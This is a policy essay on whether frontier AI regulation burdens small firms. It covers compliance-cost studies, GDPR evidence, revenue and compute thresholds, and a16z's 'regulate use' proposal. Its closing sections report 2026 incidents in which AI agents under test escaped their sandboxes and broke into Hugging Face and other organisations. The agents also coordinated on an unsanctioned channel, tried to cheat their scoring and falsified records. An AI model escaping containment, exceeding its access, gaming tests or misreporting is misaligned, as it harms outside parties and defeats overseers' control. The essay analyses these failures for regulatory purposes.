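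Some rules might even protect the lead. Abiri lists the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model and a breach at OpenAI that year among the ways AI knowledge spreads. Moving faster does not help a country much if its rivals can copy the result. Anyone who takes the rivalry with China seriously therefore has a reason to want AI companies to guard their models' weights, and to want the government to learn of any theft promptly.

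## Compliance costs, small firms and size thresholds

Anyone can check the economics of the Little Tech argument without trusting a16z. Some compliance costs are fixed, which means that they don't grow with the firm. A lawyer charges about the same to read a statute for a company with a hundred customers as for one with a hundred million. As a share of revenue, the burden of such a cost is:

burden = fixed cost ÷ revenue

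Suppose that a law costs every firm it covers $500,000 a year. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual law.

| Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if it exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 25% | 0 |
| $50 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The exemption cuts the smallest firm's burden from 5,000 times the largest firm's to zero. The heaviest burden, 0.1 percent, then falls on a firm that has just reached the threshold.

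Revenue is a poor benchmark for a new company, which often has none and runs on investors' money. One a16z programme invests up to $1 million in teams of two or three people. Complying with the law in this example would cost half of that maximum in a year.

Few rules have purely fixed costs, though. If a developer has to test every model it releases, a company with ten models pays more than a company with one. Whether a rule favours large firms depends on how much of its cost is fixed and which firms it exempts.

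### What American firms spend on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance costs for firms of every size. They scored 19,636 occupational tasks from a government database by how closely each relates to regulation. They used a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, covering 2002 to 2014, to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks. The average was 1.34 percent on their most conservative measure and 3.33 percent on a broad one that includes tax compliance. The broad measure came to $239 billion for the whole economy in 2014.

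This share rises until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. Mid-sized firms spend a share about 47 percent larger than the smallest firms do, and 18 percent larger than the largest firms do. If fixed costs were all that mattered, the share would fall steadily as firms grew.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to exemptions, because many American rules apply only to firms above a certain size. They attribute the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can hand the work to specialists. They found no sign that lenient enforcement against small firms explains the pattern. So a16z is right that large firms comply more cheaply than mid-sized ones, but judging by the same data, exemptions appear to protect small firms, on average, from most of the disadvantage.

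The study probably understates the compliance burden on the youngest companies. It counts a firm's own employees and equipment but leaves out what the firm pays outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance spending in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but a three-person company with no general counsel may buy nearly all its legal help from outside. The study also doesn't separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules, which older firms have already paid.

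### Venture investment after the GDPR

The GDPR, Europe's privacy law, is a useful test because it has only narrow exemptions for small firms, so it resembles the middle column of the table.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. They used the same difference-in-differences method as Lerner and Rafert. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that monthly European deals fell 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old and about 31 percent for companies that depend heavily on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

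The pattern fits the Little Tech argument, because young companies lost more. But the fall is relative to American investment, so European investment need not have shrunk. If European deals had risen from 100 to 110 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 149, this method would also show a fall of about 26 percent. CCIA's *Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital Funded Startups* (2026) describes European venture and startup activity as generally increasing through 2021. CCIA was arguing against other European rules at the time and had no reason to present the GDPR favorably.

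ITIF, the think tank that published Bennett's paper on the internet's design, uses the 26 percent figure in *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) as evidence that small startups cannot bear the burden of the law. If ITIF took the number from Jia, Jin and Wagman, it presented a fall in the number of deals during the law's first year as a fall in the amount invested since 2018.

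A follow-up study with some of the same economists makes the cause less clear. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises its first version, which covers 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. European deals led by American investors fell 21 percent relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell 13 percent. Among European investors, the economists found no statistically significant decline in either. The American pullback also became smaller over time. (Two of the economists acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy research group.)

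A startup in Berlin has the same GDPR compliance costs whether its investors are European or American. If those costs had made European startups much worse investments, European investors should have pulled back too. They may have done so by an amount too small for the study to detect. More likely, much of the loss of American investment came from unfamiliarity, since Americans had trouble judging what a new foreign law would require. After the GDPR took effect, American investors more often joined deals as junior partners alongside Europeans, which is consistent with wanting someone nearby who understood the rules.

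In a revised version of the study, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, add a third comparison, between industries that depend more and less on data:

effect = (change in data-heavy − change in other industries, Europe) − (the same difference, United States)

This removes the effect of anything that affected all European startups equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell 19.2 percent by this measure. The claim that the law had some effect on investment therefore seems fairly well supported, but the effect is smaller and more specific than the slogan suggests, and the data end too early to show whether it lasted.

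### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the GDPR's effect on mobile apps by tracking 4.1 million of them in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by almost a million within about a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues argue that the apps that were never launched matter more than the old ones that disappeared, most of which had few users. Developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost. Because they predict revenue badly, a higher cost stops some apps that would have become hits, as well as apps that nobody would have wanted. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. The researchers estimate that users would eventually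 lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from the app market. Their study is a strong attempt to measure Bastiat's unseen costs, which are central to Thierer's argument.

Within weeks, two Oxford computer scientists objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, argue that the study measured the effect of these removals and that nobody can separate it from the effect of the GDPR without data from Google. Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time in the Play Store's ten years. They point out that the decline began in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, with a loss of 116,654 apps in one day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, roughly what it had lost beforehand. Europe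 also provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the world's Android apps.

This objection is strong against the claim about apps that disappeared but weaker against the claim about new apps, because launches in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the fall on both platforms began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues think, or the app boom may have been ending. The usual test would be a comparison with apps the law doesn't cover, but almost none exist, because the GDPR applies to any app with European users.

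Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers don't depend on what Google did, and they leave out developers who had quit entirely. They suggest that the law burdened small developers, but they fall far short of showing that it cut launches by half.

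Part of that cost was an intended effect of the law. In the same survey, 38 percent of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, as did almost all developers who sold data to third parties. A law that restricts the sale of personal data is supposed to reduce income from selling it. The frontier AI laws don't restrict how a developer earns money, so this part of the cost has no obvious equivalent under them.

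### Customers who prefer a large supplier

Regulation can also help large companies by changing what their customers buy. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell 15 percent. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. A separate study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, covered more than 110,000 websites over 18 months and found that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained it.

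A website owner who worries about a supplier's compliance may keep the best-known one, so this could have happened without legal fees bankrupting any small supplier. Andreessen and Horowitz fear a similar outcome, although Google didn't have to lobby for this one.

In the first study, the overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. So the effect on concentration probably lasted only where enforcement was a serious threat. Buyers of AI could behave in the same way. A hospital that comes to expect a published safety framework from every supplier may ask a ten-person company for one, even though no law requires that company to have it.

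### French firms near 50 employees

A firm may avoid growing in order to keep an exemption. In France, for example, a firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and take on several other duties.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of firms with patents drops just below 50 employees. That could have other causes, so they also examined how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovate more after such growth, but those just under the threshold responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from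 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of that loss comes from firms that innovate less once they have grown, because further growth increases their regulatory burden.

The damage was limited to incremental inventions. A firm that expects to pay for crossing a threshold has little reason to do so for a small improvement, but it will still cross for a big one. If AI companies behave similarly, a threshold should do little to discourage anyone who hopes to build a leading model.

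Other economists doubt that the French firms stayed as small as they claimed. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, noticed that the large cluster of firms at 49 employees appears in the figures that employers declare for tax purposes. The French policy institute IPP (2022) reports that the cluster disappears when researchers count the workforce from administrative records on individual employees. Many employers apparently grew and didn't report it, because the penalty for misreporting was small. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth, and that its costs might be smaller than earlier studies found. This weakens the argument that thresholds stunt firms, but it also points to an enforcement problem for legislators, since it means that many firms escaped the rules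 by misreporting their size.

An AI company would find it harder to hide $500 million in revenue from its auditors than a French firm would to hide its fiftieth employee. But it could end a training run just below the computing threshold. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would use 5 percent less computing power than the threshold and avoid every duty that begins at 10^26.

### Who the frontier laws cover

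The GDPR applied to millions of firms, but the frontier AI laws apply to very few because they set thresholds for the computing used to build a model and, in the three state laws now enacted, for the developer's revenue.

| Measure | Computing threshold | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations, or 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for fine-tuning |
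| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year for the full duties |
| RAISE Act, New York (final version) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| SB 315, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption; the European Commission can also designate a model | None |

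By a rough calculation, training a model that reaches these thresholds costs far more than a garage startup could afford. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. At the European threshold, the cost is about $14 million.

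Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so any list of covered companies in late 2026 is an estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both tests in the state laws. Microsoft, Amazon and the largest Chinese developers might also meet them, which would make perhaps ten companies. The European tier probably covers more than a dozen, including Mistral, a French startup founded in 2023. The AI Act is therefore the only one of these measures in force that plausibly puts its main duties on a company most people would call Little Tech.

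Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, and the law's fines for late or missing documents apply only to large developers. At the prices above, such a startup has already spent more than $100 million on a training run, so a basic report is unlikely to threaten its finances.

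Supporters of regulation also have reason to dislike the revenue test, because revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply and isn't directly connected to what its model can do. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as dangerous as any other company's and be exempt from most of the duties. SB 1047's training-cost test would have covered that laboratory.

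### Published cost estimates

The dispute over compliance costs contains few figures. In a letter opposing SB 1047, NVCA (2024), the American venture capital association, wrote that compliance has "an outsized impact on these small, resource-constrained teams", but it did not estimate the cost per company. It reported that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far that year, an average of about $36 million each. The average startup could have spent everything it had raised that year on a single training run and still been far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

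When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of complying with a different part of the law, the rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. For a system worth about €170,000, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or around 4 percent, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission had reason to keep the estimate low because it was defending its own proposal.

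Suppose that, to comply with the frontier laws, a company hires ten people at $300,000 each and pays an auditor $1 million, for a total of $4 million a year. That would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.04 percent for one with $10 billion. It is also less than 3 percent of the cost of the training run above. Intrusive audits could make the real figure several times higher, but it would still be small compared with what these companies spend on computing. The rules would cost a company more if they delayed a release by months, because a competitor could take its customers in the meantime.

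If the company with $500 million in revenue keeps a fifth of it as profit, the $4 million is 4 percent of that profit, more than the 2.6 percent that Aghion and colleagues estimate for the French threshold. At $10 billion in revenue and the same margin, it is only 0.2 percent. The cost of the AI duties is mostly fixed, so it takes a smaller share of profit as the company grows, whereas a French works council's minimum budget rises with the payroll.

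### How the burden can reach exempt firms

The direct form of the Little Tech argument therefore doesn't apply to the American frontier laws as written. The indirect forms are better, though some are much stronger than others.

Covered developers may pass their costs on to the startups that use their models. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $20 million a year on compliance, five times the figure above, and recovers all of it through higher prices. Its prices rise by 0.2 percent, and a startup that spends $500,000 a year on the model pays an extra $1,000, which is too little to worry about. A startup would have more to fear if the developer withdrew a useful feature or added contract terms to limit its own legal risk, though nobody can estimate those effects in advance.

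Fewer open-weight releases would hurt startups much more, because many of them build on open models. None of the three enacted state laws forbids developers to publish weights, but they require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, which is harder to do for a model that nobody can recall. A company that earns little from an open release might decide that the legal risk isn't worth it. The AI Act gives a more direct reason for caution, because it exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are in the systemic-risk tier. It is hard to establish whether these rules have stopped any release, since companies also keep weights private for commercial reasons. The loss would also fall mainly on startups that need the best open models, because smaller models stay below the thresholds.

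Legislators could lower the thresholds later. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In Europe, the Commission can amend the computing threshold itself, so startups there have to trust officials more than startups in California do. One reason to lower a fixed threshold is that better training methods can make it obsolete, as Winter and Bullock argued about SB 1047. Startups therefore can't rely on keeping their exemptions, although a state would remove them only after a public fight.

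Even an unchanged threshold will cover smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the $139 million training run would cost about $35 million, roughly what NVCA's average startup had raised. In the states, the revenue test would still exempt such a company from the main duties. Europe has no revenue test, and the same fall in prices would cut the cost of reaching its threshold to about $3.5 million. Ordinary startups could afford that, so the lack of a size exemption is a real defect of the European tier.

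Fast-growing companies will cross the $500 million revenue threshold, and a16z's business depends on finding such companies. Firms in the French research stayed below their threshold because crossing it would have cost them more than they would have gained from a little extra growth. For an AI company with a 20 percent profit margin, $20 million of extra revenue would pay for the $4 million in compliance costs. A company that doubles its revenue every year would reach an annual rate of $520 million about three weeks after passing $500 million. SB 53 also applies its threshold to revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes it in March has until at least January to prepare. A founder seems unlikely to give up a chance to build frontier models because of these costs. A slow-growing company with thin margins might hesitate, but few such companies train frontier models.

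The last of these arguments concerns laws on the use of AI, which often do reach small firms. Perault argues on the a16z podcast that legislators consider each new bill separately, while a founder must comply with all of them. He is right that these burdens add up. For example, a hypothetical startup that sells in ten states and pays $20,000 a year to comply with each state's rules would pay $200,000 in total. If its revenue is $2 million, that is 10 percent of revenue, though each legislature's own law accounts for only 1 percent.

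His examples are less convincing. He says that two people in a California garage have to deal with SB 53, rules on the origin of training data, and the state's privacy law. SB 53 would apply to them only if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The privacy law mostly covers companies that have more than about $25 million in revenue, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. But one of the rules on training data requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used, has no exemption for small companies, and can apply to a startup that only fine-tunes somebody else's model.

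Hiring software is a better example for the fixed-cost argument, which applies to it in full. Since 2023, New York City has required an annual bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates, and Illinois has separate rules on AI in employment decisions. A small company that sells such a tool has to satisfy customers in both places, and it can't avoid the cost by using less computing power. The benefits may still justify the rules, since a biased tool harms applicants whatever the size of the company that built it.

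Lawmakers can reduce this burden without dropping the protection. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the "regulatory sandboxes" that the AI Act requires European countries to set up, in which a company tests its system under official supervision and faces no fines as long as it follows an agreed plan. The paper presents sandboxes as a benefit to small firms. They probably do help the firms that get a place, but officials can supervise only a limited number of companies, and founders still have to find time to apply. Common definitions and a shared audit accepted by every US state would help more companies, because each would pay the fixed cost only once. The campaign for federal preemption relies on similar reasoning, although the startups' problem comes mainly from laws on hiring, privacy and training data, not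 from the frontier AI laws.

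## The proposal to regulate use and not development

When a16z asks lawmakers to regulate the use of AI and leave development alone, it mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws, which would give founders few new rules to learn. The request may otherwise seem odd, because laws on hiring tools and privacy mostly govern what companies do with AI, not how they build it.

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should treat AI as they treat hammers and the internet's basic protocols. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature responds by telling companies how to make hammers. Governments also left the internet's protocols alone, and anyone who used them to break the law was still liable. Under Perault's proposal, prosecutors would get technical training, agencies would share information, and legislatures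 would pass a new law only if evidence showed a gap in existing law and the benefits exceeded the costs. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* adds that such a law should address "marginal risks", meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it.

Perault's history is selective. Governments regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, and often require tests before sale. Even computers have to meet federal limits on radio interference. Legislatures could leave hammers and internet protocols unregulated because neither does damage until somebody uses it. His comparison holds only if the same is true of AI models.

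### What a16z would have Congress enact

Perault complains on a16z's podcast that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate". His complaint is partly justified, because the firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* contains a fair amount of regulation. Under the roadmap, Congress would declare that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws apply to people who break them using AI, and would give agencies the money and experts to bring cases. AI services would need a parent's consent before accepting a child under 13. For teenagers, they would have to offer parental controls, disclose that the system isn't human, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

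The rules for teenagers set requirements for product design before any harm occurs, so use-based regulation does not have to wait for harm. It can also apply to very small companies. Two founders who build a homework chatbot would have to write the suicide procedure, and a16z mentions no exemption for them.

The firm also suggests that a federal office test AI for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". This is a significant concession, since such tests examine the model itself. But a16z calls the idea "one option", and doesn't say whether developers would have to submit their models or act on a bad result. The firm also claims that AI adds no new cybersecurity risk because it helps defenders as well as attackers. That doesn't follow, because attackers could still benefit more than defenders, or sooner.

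On transparency, a16z would accept a short list of "AI model facts", which it compares to a nutrition label. Developers would disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data cover, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. Buyers might find the list convenient, but it would not cover how the company tested the model, how it contained the model during testing, or what went wrong, which are the subjects the state frontier laws focus on.

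The omission matters more because a16z wants Congress to "take the lead in regulating model development" while states police harmful uses. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* likewise gives the federal government responsibility for laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, and a White House framework would bar states from regulating development. The firm therefore accepts that a government may regulate development, but it wants only Congress to do so and asks Congress for very little. If Congress displaced the state laws and enacted only the list of model facts, the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents would disappear.

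### Who is liable for a fraud

Suppose a man uses an AI-generated voice to impersonate a woman's grandson and persuades her to send him $20,000. He made the voice with an app from a small startup, which rents its model from a large AI laboratory.

| Approach | The fraudster | The startup | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law on harmful use | Liable for fraud | Liable if it knowingly helped or perhaps if it was negligent | Usually not liable |
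| Add a frontier safety law | No change | No change | Fined only if it broke its own duties under that law |
| Make developers liable for misuse | Liable for fraud | Perhaps liable | Liable for the fraud too |

Perault is right that a frontier safety law does nothing for this victim. It doesn't make the fraudster any more guilty, and a $20,000 loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. The best way to help her is probably to give the police enough staff to find him. If he lives abroad and has spent the money, though, she is unlikely to recover much from him, and her chance of compensation depends on whether the startup was careless.

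Andreessen objects strongly to the approach in the bottom row. In Asianet Newsable's *a16z’s Marc Andreessen Calls Proposed Developer Liability Rule In The CLARITY Act*, he compares it to blaming a hotel owner for a guest's crime, or a carmaker for a getaway car. Although he was discussing cryptocurrency software, the reasoning also applies to AI. But American courts sometimes hold a hotel liable if it ignored an obvious danger to its guests, so the hotel comparison supports liability for negligence rather than complete immunity. The roadmap takes this more moderate position. It would keep negligence claims and let judges consider whether a company had taken good-faith precautions suitable for its size.

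Use-based regulation has advantages in cases like this one. It applies to any model, even one trained with far less computing power than the frontier laws' threshold, and voice fraud doesn't need a frontier model. It also suits risks that depend on the setting. A model that summarises documents can do little harm in a bookshop but could cause a death in a hospital that relies on its summaries of patients' allergies. An inspector who studied only the model would have trouble telling these cases apart.

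Developers of open-weight models benefit the most, because they can't watch or stop the people who download their work. If they had to pay for every fraud that a stranger committed with it, many would stop publishing. But victims are less protected, because a fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer has no supplier who might notice what he is doing and close his account.

### The 2026 incidents

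AI can also cause harm without a fraudster or a customer. In 2026 several companies found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had entered other organisations' computers during testing. The model that did most of the damage was unreleased, and nobody had asked it to attack a real company.

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the order of events.

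| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices around this time |
| 27 June | An alarm goes off during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | It shuts the service down, makes repairs, and resumes testing on 7 July |
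| 8 July | Agents start reaching the internet again | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| 19–21 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to discover its own role | It tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

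The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

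OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found that three of its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another put harmful software online, where it ran on 15 computers within about an hour. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

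Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, though some of these may not have affected outsiders.

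The incidents undermine the assumption behind the hammer comparison. These models did damage before they had any customers, and in one respect they were more dangerous then than after release, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal settings could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Development also contributed to the incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

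*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) made a similar criticism before any of this was known. It argues that regulators concentrate on the late stages of an AI system's life, when design choices are already hard to undo. It also proposes that the law treat some AI systems as a new kind of social actor alongside people, states and businesses, but the timing problem exists whether or not one accepts that idea.

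### Whether the harm was concrete

These incidents meet Thierer's demand for evidence of "concrete potential harm", because the harm actually occurred. Outsiders who had never agreed to take part in anyone's trial and error lost control of their systems and data.

The incidents don't meet Thierer's stricter test for restricting a technology in advance, which requires catastrophic or irreversible harm. Nobody died, and Hugging Face contained the attack within days. A supporter of Thierer could fairly say that people saw the error and corrected it, which is how his default is supposed to work.

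These incidents are good evidence that a test environment can fail and that a company can miss the warnings for weeks, but they aren't evidence that a model can cause mass deaths. Still, if a more dangerous model escaped in the same way, its developer might be just as slow to notice, and the later response would prevent much less of the damage. Someone who accepts Thierer's demand for evidence now has a reason to support rules on containing and reporting such failures, though not necessarily the rest of the frontier laws.

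### How far existing law reaches

The best defence of a16z's position is that an AI company uses its model when it runs a test. OpenAI set the agents to work, so the ordinary law on break-ins and negligence should apply to it as to anyone else. This reading is sensible, but it removes most of the distinction between use and development, because a rule on how to run a test safely would then regulate use too.

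Criminal law doesn't fit these events well. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a court can't convict a model. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

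A negligence lawsuit looks more promising. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused Hugging Face's losses. The warnings in May and June would help it a lot. However, many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords may count as such a loss.

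The more basic problem, as Anthropic's cases show, is that an organisation can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about. Even Hugging Face, which noticed at once, didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Public officials can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that 15 states told it to preserve documents. But those demands came after OpenAI had made the incident public.

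Delangue takes a position between the two sides. He told an interviewer that existing law on cyberattacks already works well and that the main task is to enforce and adapt it, adding, "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel" (Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026)). According to The Next Web, he also wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. His company depends on open models, so he has reason to prefer penalties for attacks to limits on publishing models. Still, the combination makes sense, because existing penalties may be adequate but can be applied only to incidents that somebody has discovered.

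### What a development-stage duty would have added

Advocates of the frontier laws can't claim that those laws would have prevented these incidents. California's SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, but it mainly requires reports of incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds. SB 53 also covers some deception by models, as do the New York and Illinois laws, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. But OpenAI could have argued that this didn't show enough added risk of catastrophe for the law to cover it.

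European law has a different gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that played the larger part in the incident. The duty might still cover the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell.

A better rule would require a report whenever a model reaches external systems without permission, even if the model is unreleased and no one is hurt. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the May episode by about 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The report alone would not have stopped anything, but having to file it might have made senior managers look at the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the episode's significance even in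 early July. If regulators had passed the warning on, other companies could have checked their own tests. Anthropic found all its cases within two days of starting to look, so it might have found them in early June.

That kind of duty would not have helped with the Anthropic incidents in April, since Anthropic didn't know about them, but a containment duty might have. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to watch the tests as they ran, both of which are ordinary precautions. OpenAI's case is harder, because its test network was supposed to be closed and the agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI would have formally complied with a rule requiring a closed network. It might have worked on 27 June to require that a test be suspended after a serious alarm until someone senior had reviewed it.

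Mandatory testing could make this problem worse. Most of these break-ins happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, so a law that only required more of these tests would have created more opportunities for break-ins. Legislators who require the tests also need to require containment.

Containment rules could both hurt and help Little Tech. Anthropic ran its faulty tests with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and strict rules could be expensive for small firms that do this work. But Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, had to clean up after OpenAI's test. A containment rule for the largest laboratories would protect startups from accidents they cannot foresee or prevent.

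Several organisations have proposed rules of this kind. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants minimum federal standards for safety frameworks, independent checks on whether companies meet them, and more information for the government about frontier development. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's essay in Homeland Security News Wire, starts from harm as a16z does but reaches a broader conclusion. It identifies interests that AI can damage, such as privacy and safety, and assigns duties to whichever systems, organisations and people affect them. Developers would not be exempt merely because they had no customers yet.

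### What the companies did without a law

Opponents of new duties can reply that the companies responded well without them. OpenAI told the public one day after it linked its agents to the attack. It stopped the tests, shut down the whole family of research models and invited outside investigators. CyberScoop reports that it has also promised tighter test networks, alerts to staff within 30 minutes, and an automatic pause if a problem remains unresolved. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it later paused some training too. A regulator would probably have needed months to order these steps.

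This is a serious argument, since it shows that reputation and the fear of lawsuits can make companies act quickly. But OpenAI disclosed its part only after the victim had announced the attack. It didn't tell the public about the May episode at the time, when a warning would have been most useful. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, so both disclosures depended on Hugging Face noticing an intruder.

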